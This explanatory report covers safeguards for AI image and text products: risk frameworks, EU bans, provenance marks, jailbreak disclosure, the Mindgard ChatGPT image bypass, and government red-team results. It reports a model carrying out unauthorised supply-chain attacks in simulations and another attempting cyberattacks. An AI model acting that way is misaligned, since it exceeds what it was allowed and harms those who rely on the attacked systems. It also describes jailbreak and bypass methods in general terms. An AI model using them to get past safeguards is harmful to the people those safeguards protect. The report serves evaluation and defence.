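The low scores for analysis and thresholds matter most for release decisions. Stelling and colleagues want companies to set thresholds in pairs, so that when measured danger reaches a certain level, measured safeguard performance must reach a matching level. For example, if an expert judged that more than one in 100 test pictures would help a novice make a weapon, the monitor might have to catch 99% of such pictures. For Images 2.0, OpenAI published the finding that triggered extra safeguards but no matching requirement for how well those safeguards had to work.

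Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. The scores measure written commitments, so they don't establish how good a company's safeguards are or whether it follows its framework. They date from 2025 and don't reflect later revisions to the frameworks.

### What the law requires

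Lawmakers have begun to give these frameworks legal force. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can show that it complies by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but what would count as a violation remains unclear.

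The EU has also added two bans that affect image generators. From December 2, 2026, they prohibit certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator, the bans cover putting such systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. ComplexDiscovery (2026) identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and reports that violations carry the AI Act's highest tier of penalties.

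A general image generator can fall under the ban even if its provider never intended it to make such pictures. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, explains that the ban applies to a provider in either of two situations:

- The provider intends the system to make this material.
- The system's design, training, architecture or functions make the result "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to prevent it.

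For deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, the ban depends on what they use it for.

Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, describes the required measures as "reasonable and adequate" but leaves out "technical". The difference could matter to a company that relies on its terms of use, because a written rule is not a technical measure. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), which covers the provisional deal in May, mentions only "reasonable" measures.

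None of these summaries gives a maximum permitted failure rate. The word "reproducible" suggests that a one-off result wouldn't trigger the ban, but a request that repeatedly undresses people in photographs probably would if the provider had done little to stop it. The company with the photo editor would therefore want records of which attacks it tested, how often they worked and how quickly it fixed the problem.

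It would also want to measure these images separately. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 puts fabricated or compromising pictures of real people in an "other" category with religious satire and jailbreak attempts, so it gives no separate rate for the intimate images that the EU bans.

EDRi, the European digital-rights network, supports the purpose of the bans, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that lawmakers rushed them and used the wrong process, since the AI Act already had a procedure for adding prohibitions. It also objects that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits.

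### When developers grade themselves

For most harms, the company that will profit from a release still chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the product has passed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High models "super vague", because "sufficiently minimize" could describe the right safeguards for any level of danger. A company is unlikely to fail under a standard this vague, because it can decide what counts as passing after it sees the results.

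Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another clause in the framework, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One argument for such a clause is that a careful company that holds back may lose customers to a careless one. But if several companies have the same exception, one weak release could lower standards at all of them. Stelling and colleagues raise this concern about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

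Developers can also argue that the science isn't advanced enough to set fixed numbers. The uncertainty in the example safety case supports this argument, and Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be practical for now. But this doesn't excuse weak governance, because a company can appoint a risk officer or involve internal auditors without better science. The median score for having a dedicated risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audits.

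Fines for breaking a published framework would make promises harder to ignore, but they might also encourage companies to promise less, especially if the law lets each company write its own commitments. The EU bans avoid this problem because the provider doesn't choose the standard, though regulators and courts will have to decide what "adequate" means.

Outside assessors can address part of the objection without waiting for a court. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangements include secure access on OpenAI's premises and procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessments should make it harder for OpenAI to overlook a weak safeguard, but under its April 2025 framework, its leadership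 can still decide to release the product.

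## Watching use and repairing safeguards after release

Before release, testers can only try the requests they think of. Once the product is public, the developer can study what people ask for, look for misuse that got past the live checks and repair whatever failed. This review happens after the user has received the answer, so it comes too late to protect the first victim. It can still stop the same person from continuing and make the next person's attempt harder.

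### Patterns across many requests

A live filter usually judges one request or answer at a time, so it can miss the repeated attempts that stored conversations reveal.

| Safeguard | What it adds to a live filter | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review of stored conversations | Finds patterns across requests, and can use a slower model because nobody is waiting | Take back an answer |
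| Human reviewers | Work out what the user was trying to do and correct the software's mistakes | Read more than a small share of conversations |
| Account suspension | Stops a persistent user, however they would have worded the next request | Delete pictures the user has saved |
| Reports to authorities | Can start an investigation of the person behind the account | Guarantee that anyone acts |

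Counting flags by account makes weak evidence much stronger. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests and catches 80% of forbidden ones. Someone who makes 100 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of five or more. Someone who makes ten forbidden requests has a 99% chance of at least five. If 100 of a product's million users were misusing it in this way, a five-flag rule would pick out about 99 of them, along with about 160 innocent people.

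So most of the people it picked out would still be innocent. Real mistakes are also less evenly spread across users than this calculation assumes. A crime novelist, for example, could be flagged five times in an afternoon. This is a good reason to have a person review the conversations before the company suspends anyone. For biological misuse of ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI combines human reviewers with reasoning models that have strong biological knowledge.

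OpenAI acknowledges that some users it has banned for illegal activity open new accounts, and its investigations team looks for them. The company reports confirmed child sexual abuse material to authorities, including the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives such reports.

It is hard to judge how well any of this works because OpenAI's two 2026 cards for image products contain no enforcement figures. They describe suspensions "in some cases" of ongoing misuse, but not how many accounts OpenAI suspended, how long the misuse had lasted or how often the suspensions were mistaken. The time from a user's first violation to suspension would be especially useful, because faster suspensions protect more people.

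Keeping fewer records weakens all of these safeguards, so API customers with zero data retention have to do more monitoring themselves.

### Marking a picture so that others can trace it

The developer can no longer check how people use an image once it leaves the product, but the C2PA metadata and SynthID watermark in OpenAI's images can help others trace them.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is the industry group behind the standard. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the standard's basic unit is the *manifest*, a signed set of statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. When an image generator makes a picture, it writes the manifest, ties it cryptographically to the picture and signs it with a certificate that identifies the company. If someone later alters either one, they no longer match and the check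 fails. Cameras can sign photographs in the same way, and the first consumer camera to do so was Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023.

SynthID changes the pixels or the sound itself in a way that people don't notice but a detector can find. This watermark carries much less information than a manifest but survives some changes that would remove the manifest.

| | C2PA metadata | SynthID watermark |
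|---|---|---|
| What it can record | The company, the tool, the time and any edits | That the file came from a supported generator, sometimes with the model and time |
| How to check it | Verify the signature and who issued it | Run the detector on the image or audio |
| What can remove it | Screenshots, resizing, file conversion and many uploads | Heavy compression, cropping, noise or editing; an audio clip may be too short |

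OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that metadata and watermarks cover some of each other's weaknesses. For example, a screenshot may destroy the metadata but leave the watermark. OpenAI has added C2PA metadata to images since 2024. In April 2026, it was also using a watermark, but only its internal tools could help check it, so the watermark was of little use to journalists. In May, it adopted SynthID and opened a website where anyone can check a file. In October, it extended its marking to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

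According to OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance*, the check returns a separate result for each mark. For C2PA, it reports "detected" only if the signature is valid, OpenAI issued the manifest, and the manifest records that AI generated the image. A tampered manifest or one from another company produces "not_detected".

People could easily misread that second result as proof that a picture is real. The picture might come from another company's generator or an older OpenAI model, or it might have lost its marks after it was made. Marking has also varied between OpenAI's products. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database found that a version of the video generator Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor C2PA metadata. It also found online services that remove the visible watermark.

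A positive result has limits too. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes a file's history from the truth of what it shows. A camera can correctly sign a photograph of a staged event, and someone can use AI to remove a lamp post from an honest photograph without making it misleading. The result also doesn't identify who made the picture. If a school found a fake, degrading picture of a teacher, the check might establish that ChatGPT made it, but the school would still need OpenAI or the police to find out who asked for it.

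### Whether platforms show the marks

Most people will never upload a picture to a checking tool, so they depend on social media platforms to find the mark and show a label. Independent audits in 2025 and 2026 found that platforms often don't.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in 2025 and again in early 2026. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded marked output from ten popular generators to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit that has not yet been peer reviewed. They also collected 10,722 public posts and had experts examine 500.

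| Audit | What it tested | Share that platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos, on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Uploads that carried standard marks, on four platforms | 61% |
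| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Deepfakes that experts found among public posts | 33% |

Platforms seem to have made some progress, although the audits used different generators and platforms. Every platform except Instagram did better in Indicator's second audit than in its first. Automatic labelling has also become more common. In August 2025, the research group AI Forensics studied TikTok accounts that used AI agents to post, and found that TikTok had labelled 1% of their posts and the accounts' owners 30%. By the time Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their audit, all four platforms they studied were labelling some content automatically.

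The 61% is a best case, because the researchers knew those files carried marks when they uploaded them. The deepfakes in public posts may have lost their marks or never had any. Labels matter most for these pictures, which had a median of 160,000 views.

Some failures occur because companies use different metadata to record that a picture is AI-generated. Indicator found in March that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata to pictures from its own generator, although Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta instead used a field managed by IPTC, another standards body. According to IPTC, Instagram recognised some of these pictures as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. The device Indicator used to upload a picture could also affect whether a label appeared.

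Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms also commonly strip the marks from files after upload. If someone saves a picture from one platform and posts it on another, the second platform may have nothing left to detect. Checking for watermarks as well as metadata would help, but detectors vary in quality. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six and fooled five of them.

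EU law covers only part of this chain. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required providers of generators to add machine-readable marks to their output, with four more months for systems already on the market. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them, but the Act exempts purely personal use, which could cover a large share of what people post. The Digital Services Act lists prominent labels as one way for the biggest platforms to reduce serious risks, but doesn't directly require them.

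Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labels helped people recognise AI content but also made them more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. If a platform labels only a third of its deepfakes, people may therefore trust the rest more than if none were labelled.

### Where to report a broken safeguard

Account reviews and marks help a developer respond to misuse, but outsiders are the first to find many weaknesses. Software companies have long invited researchers to report security flaws, and some pay for the reports through *bug bounties*. *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 publication by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discusses how to adapt these practices for AI safeguards.

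The agencies propose bounty programmes and disclosure programmes for *safeguard bypasses*, meaning ways around an AI product's protections. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises their advice. A developer should:

- define the scope clearly, so participants know what counts as success
- do its own review and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders
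- make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID.

The agencies also warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work, and that running a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. A company without mature security processes may mishandle the reports. The agencies leave open how to rate a weakness when the developer doesn't know where customers will use the model, and what to do about attacks that work on several companies' models.

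Reported failures are harder to reproduce in a safeguard than in most software. A flaw in a login page usually behaves the same way each time until a patch closes it, but an image generator can refuse a request on Monday and fulfil it on Tuesday. A fix for one wording of a request may also fail to cover another.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% provided no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific risks.

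In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that, among the largest developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then decides how serious the finding is, using criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic also has an unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, open to anyone, with no confidentiality agreement.

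Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuitable for these problems because they need long-term work across several disciplines. It directs people to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and that researchers can't describe their method through a thumbs-down button. Both sides may be right about different cases, since a filter is quicker to change than a model.

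Confidentiality is useful because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help criminals. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe agreements under which researchers need permission to discuss even problems the company has already fixed. They suggest letting researchers warn governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed.

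These programmes also leave out most of the harms that worry users of image products. Neither company's bounty, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, would apply if a researcher got a chatbot to make violent or sexual pictures, because the finding would not involve weapons or hacking.

### Mindgard's report on ChatGPT's images

Mindgard, a British company that sells red teaming, told OpenAI on January 28, 2026 that ChatGPT could produce sexualised images of both invented and real people, according to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). It published that finding three weeks later.

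In May, Mindgard reported another weakness. People were sharing a prompt online because it produced funny pictures. When Mindgard changed it slightly, ChatGPT produced gory and sexualised images of adults, although the prompt didn't ask for them. MyJoyOnline, which republished the BBC's June report on the case, describes what followed:

1. Mindgard sent OpenAI its findings and received an automated reply.
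2. The researchers believe that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they could easily get around the block.
3. The BBC contacted OpenAI, which announced additional safeguards against "this type of prompt".
4. The researchers made further small changes and still got disturbing images. OpenAI continued to add measures.

Mindgard also showed the BBC a new fake image of the kind it had reported in January. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers had found another way to make such images.

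Mindgard benefits commercially from such publicity, and the BBC didn't report how often the prompt worked. But journalists saw some of the images and how the researchers had prompted the chatbot, and OpenAI didn't dispute the problem.

This case is hard for layered safeguards because the request looked innocent. A prompt check had little to detect, so stopping the picture depended on the output check, which evidently let some of these images through. Blocking the prompt's wording was probably the quickest response, but it did not fix the output check. Improving that check would also protect against other prompts that lead to the same kind of picture.

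OpenAI also worked on the cause. The Indian Express reported that part of the problem was that ChatGPT generated a picture even when the request was incomplete. OpenAI said it was changing ChatGPT to ask the user for the missing details. This seems the best of the three repairs for ordinary users, because ChatGPT would ask for details they left out by accident, while a wording filter might refuse the request.

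### What a repair has to include

A good repair process starts with a person who reads the report and can send it to the team responsible. When CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. CAISI already worked with OpenAI, and the flaws involved conventional software weaknesses, which are easier to fix. Mindgard's report, by contrast, got an automated reply, and OpenAI took further action after a broadcaster called.

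The developer then has to reproduce the problem, which can take many attempts. If a prompt produces a forbidden picture 5% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing one. A handful of refusals after the fix is therefore very weak evidence that the prompt no longer gets through.

Retesting also has to cover prompt variants. The team that builds the fix should work from some of them, and other people should write a separate set that the team doesn't see. Otherwise the test will measure only whether the filter recognises prompts the team used to build it. Mindgard got past OpenAI's apparent first block with small changes, a failure that a separate set of variants would probably have revealed.

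Every fix needs a check for new over-refusal as well. The prompt in this case began as a joke that many people were using harmlessly, so a broad block on similar wording would have stopped them too. Suppose a developer tests two possible repairs on 200 unseen variants of an attack and 500 harmless requests with similar wording:

| | Variants that still produce a forbidden picture | Harmless requests refused |
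|---|---:|---:|
| Before the repair | 40 of 200 | 5 of 500 |
| Block on similar wording | 12 of 200 | 90 of 500 |
| Better output check | 10 of 200 | 9 of 500 |

The output check is the better repair here, but a developer that tested only the attacks would find almost no difference between the two. A developer might still use the wording block for a few days while improving the output check, and then remove the block.

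The developer should search its stored conversations for earlier uses of the same weakness. This would help it estimate how many people had found the problem before the researchers did, and find out whether any of them had made fakes of real people. It should also add the variants to the permanent tests it runs whenever it changes the model or a filter, since a later update could undo the repair.

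Finally, other companies need to know about a jailbreak because it may work on their products too. In July 2026, Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the technique Mindgard had used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok refused repeatedly, though Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios's request for comment. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed its safety team to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that included instructions for a chemical weapon, and had received only an automated response.

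Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take over this part of the work. It would rate each report by a common standard, warn all affected companies at once, and give them a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. It would also publish how long each company took. Software security has had a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. Developers don't yet have to respond to those reports.

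## What government testers have found

Government institutes can reach developers more easily than Mindgard did, because they often test models by agreement with the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave the first public overview of the results.

### What counts as getting through

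AISI's testers pose as attackers and try to get answers that the developer's policy forbids. They look for a universal jailbreak, so getting a single forbidden answer isn't enough. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI has studied more than 30 models, but those studies also covered scientific knowledge, hacking and other abilities, so it may not have tested every model's safeguards.

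Safeguards can still be useful despite this record. OpenAI's system cards estimate how often a fixed set of bad requests gets through, while AISI's testers find out whether a skilled person who keeps trying can get through at all. A product could stop 99% of the requests in a fixed set and still fail AISI's test, because the expert needs only one reliable way past the safeguards. Since every system fails this test, AISI also records how long the expert took.

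### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. In both tests, an expert tried to get help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects.

| | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Weakness used | Already public | New |
| Harmful requests answered | 98% | 89% |

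The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours a "roughly 40-fold improvement". The later system was clearly harder to get past, but the seven hours includes the time spent discovering a weakness, while the 10 minutes excludes the time somebody else had spent discovering the public one. Part of the difference may therefore come from whether a working attack was already public.

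Only the first attacker also has to spend the seven hours. If one person spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and shares it with 100 others, who each need 10 minutes to use it, the average is about 14 minutes per person. The extra effort required protects the public for long only if the finder keeps the method private or the developer fixes the weakness quickly.

Automation could make hours of human work a less useful measure. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

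The time taken also doesn't show how much harm an attacker could do. In this comparison, success meant that the model complied with most of the harmful requests, and AISI warns that the answers may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. A real attacker might also lose accounts along the way, and Clymer and colleagues' safety case counts that delay separately.

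### Differences between developers, harms and types of access

Three more comparisons in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* show how uneven protection is. Each gives the time an expert needed to find a strong universal jailbreak:

| What differed | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, with biological misuse in both tests | 30 minutes | More than 10 times as long |
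| The type of harm, on the same model | 10 minutes for a subject outside biology | 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes with published weights | 5 hours with a well-defended closed model |

AISI attributes the gap between developers mainly to how much work each company put into its safeguards and which products it chose to give the best ones. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems.

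Uneven protection across types of harm is more worrying for image and voice products. A monitor built to spot biological misuse may not catch misuse in other subjects. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to defend, because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate users. A strict filter on bare skin blocks family beach photographs, while one on dangerous pathogens inconveniences some researchers. Even for biological misuse, AISI found that systems answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

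### Why published weights are hard to protect

Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the system-level safeguards, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies people already have. AISI reports that basic techniques can also cheaply remove trained refusals.

Filtering the training data may hold up better, because a model can't easily output what it never learned. AISI cites early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can keep a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones, but says it is unclear how precise or effective this can be in practice.

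Open models limit how long the safeguards on closed ones can help. Using outside data, AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Strong filters on a closed model may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by months rather than prevent it. AISI still considers the delay valuable because it gives governments and companies time to prepare.

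### Capable models aren't automatically safer

To check whether more capable models are better at recognising harmful requests, AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks against them succeeded. The attacks came from a public competition on the security of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

In a linear fit, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness (*R²* = 0.097). AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into safeguards matters most. However, the competition covered a particular kind of attack, and resistance to it may not predict whether a model will refuse a harmful question about a photograph.

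A more capable main model can create a weakness, because a less capable monitor may miss a harmful exchange involving material that only the main model can interpret.

### Six hours against GPT-5.5

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as the company's strongest set of safeguards to date. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The jailbreak drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious request OpenAI had provided, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

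OpenAI's claim and AISI's result are compatible, since an expert can still break a company's best safeguards so far within a day. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes AISI needed for a subject outside biology on an earlier, unnamed model. Developers may be extending their strongest protection to cybersecurity, though tests of two different models can't establish a trend.

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks target software or services that others rely on. A filter that looks for malicious requests would be little help here, because nobody had requested the attacks.

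### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese models with published weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers one of them, which the company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI gave the model 30 cybersecurity requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when asked, without openly malicious wording, to develop working attacks on known software flaws, it refused none of 10 tasks. Like o3 with the pyrotechnics question, it seems to have reacted mainly to the wording.

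On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct.

CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched on, as the public uses them, and the Chinese models without any, as they would run on a user's own computer. This is a sensible way to find out which model is easier to misuse, but it can't show which company trained its model better, because it compares whole products with models alone. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, although a user could remove them, so the model is at least as easy to misuse as the results suggest. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's hosted service, where the results might differ.

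GLM-5.2 also shows that the delay from closed models' safeguards can be short. CAISI judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. In one of 10 attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, though the network had no active defenders. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

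An earlier test by CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found a much larger difference between Chinese and American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

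### Safety in ten languages

Safeguards can also vary with the user's language. The government institutes that produced the grading results in Vij and colleagues (January 2026) also measured how safely two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded in ten languages. They prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, violent and nonviolent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant.

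On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, by no more than about 10% to 15%. The gap appeared in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese as well as in Kiswahili. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

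Developers can't assume that a safeguard will be strongest in English. On privacy, one model's acceptability rate was about 8% lower in English than in the non-English language where it did best, and the other model's was about 14% lower.

Some unacceptable answers were invented or meaningless text rather than failed refusals, especially in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Vij and colleagues ran the exercise only once in each language, and most languages had few reviewers. The exercise tested models rather than finished products, so it gives little information about filters.

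### Testing with the developer's help

AISI tests models through an API, sometimes before their release, and works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds. This cooperation gives an institute opportunities that an outsider with an ordinary account doesn't have. When testers report a weakness before release, the developer may be able to fix it before the public can use the model.

A developer can influence what the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw. AISI sometimes receives a version with different safeguards from those in the public product. The company's policy also determines what counts as a violation, so a company that forbids less gives testers fewer violations to find. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. In November 2026, AISI warned that the choice of attacks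 can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

Cooperation also affects what the public learns. The UK AI Security Institute had previously shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The 2025 results don't name the companies or models, so a business choosing between two products can't tell which one's safeguards took 30 minutes to get past. Readers also can't tell whether the same developer made the system that took seven hours and the one that took 10 minutes.

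Government testers' arrangements with developers weaken favorable results more than unfavorable ones. If testers get past a product's safeguards with the developer's cooperation, the developer can hardly dismiss the result as the work of a hostile outsider. A claim that the safeguards withstood many hours of testing depends more on which version of the product the testers used and which requests they tried.

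CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's permission because it could download the weights and run the model on its own servers. But a government can have its own interests. When NIST released the DeepSeek results, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The Trump administration has also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and, according to NIST, to collaborate with leading American developers. This is a good reason for institutes in other countries to repeat the tests, though it doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong, and its description of the GLM-5.2 tests makes the difference in safeguards clear.

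### Little evidence on images, audio and video

AISI's findings on safeguards mainly cover language models, and its most detailed comparisons concern biological misuse. The findings don't establish how well any company's checks stop a sexual deepfake, a cloned voice or a violent video.

To test what models can do, AISI gave them photographs of laboratory problems, such as contaminated samples, and asked for advice. In mid-2025, a model did better than human experts for the first time, on two of the three types of task. A photograph can therefore help someone get expert advice on dangerous work, but the test didn't measure whether safeguards would block such a request.

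Voice may get more attention, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, to explore the technology's security and social effects. But none of the 14 red-team posts AISI listed between February 2025 and November 2026 has a title about image, audio or video safeguards.

AISI found that protection varies by developer and type of harm. This is probably true of these products too, because companies still have to choose where to focus their effort. The times AISI reported are a less useful guide, because one successful request for a fake picture can be enough to cause harm.

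## What outside tests and public failures show for images, video and voice

Government institutes have focused on text, so most outside evidence about images comes from companies, non-profits and journalists. These groups usually test a product without its developer's help, and some sell protection against the weaknesses they report.

### White Circle's test of nudity safeguards

White Circle, an AI security company, used an automated attack to try to make image generators produce nude pictures. It published a study in September 2026 and then tested newer models from OpenAI and Google. Both failed more than twice as often as their predecessors, according to EURweb. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

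| Model | Attempts that produced a forbidden picture | Approximate rate per picture |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's DALL·E 3 | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| Google's Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Google's Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% | 7.4% |

In each attempt, White Circle asked for three pictures from one prompt. The attempt succeeded if at least one of the three broke the nudity rule. If each picture has the same independent chance *p* of breaking the rule, then for Flare:

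*1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.078, so p ≈ 2.7%*

Pictures from one prompt probably tend to succeed or fail together, in which case the rate per picture would be higher, up to 7.8%.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), the September study, is more careful than many tests of this kind. Its final stage used 1,500 image requests per model, covering about 500 prompts. GPT-Image-2's rate of 3.3% therefore represents about 16 successful prompts, and the true rate for such prompts could plausibly be between 2% and 5%. The study used OpenAI's default filter setting, "auto".

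An AI grader flagged likely violations, and human reviewers then checked them. The grader flagged 5.1% of the prompts for GPT-Image-2, but the reviewers confirmed only 3.3%. For Nano Banana 2, the figures were 15.8% and 9.5%. The reviewers belonged to the research team, and they agreed only moderately about nudity, with a kappa of 0.46 to 0.57.

EURweb reports that White Circle used criteria calibrated against human reviewers when it retested the newer models, but not whether people also confirmed each violation. If 20.7% and 7.8% are the grader's own figures, they should be compared with 15.8% and 5.1%. Both newer models would still have done worse, but their violation rates would be about one-third and one-half higher, respectively, instead of more than double.

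Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports two possible explanations from White Circle. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the companies may have put more work into new abilities than into safeguards. White Circle hasn't established either explanation.

### Why OpenAI's own figures look better

OpenAI tested Flare too, and found no significant change from Images 2.0 in how often unsafe pictures got through. The two companies measured different things:

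| | OpenAI | White Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The same fixed set for each model | Prompts that the attack adapted to each model |
| What counts as a failure | An unsafe picture that the safeguards would have let through | At least one forbidden picture out of three |
| What the company tested | Its complete image safety system | The public API |
| Failure rate on sexual content, older model then newer | 2.07%, then 1.04% | 3.3%, then 7.8% |

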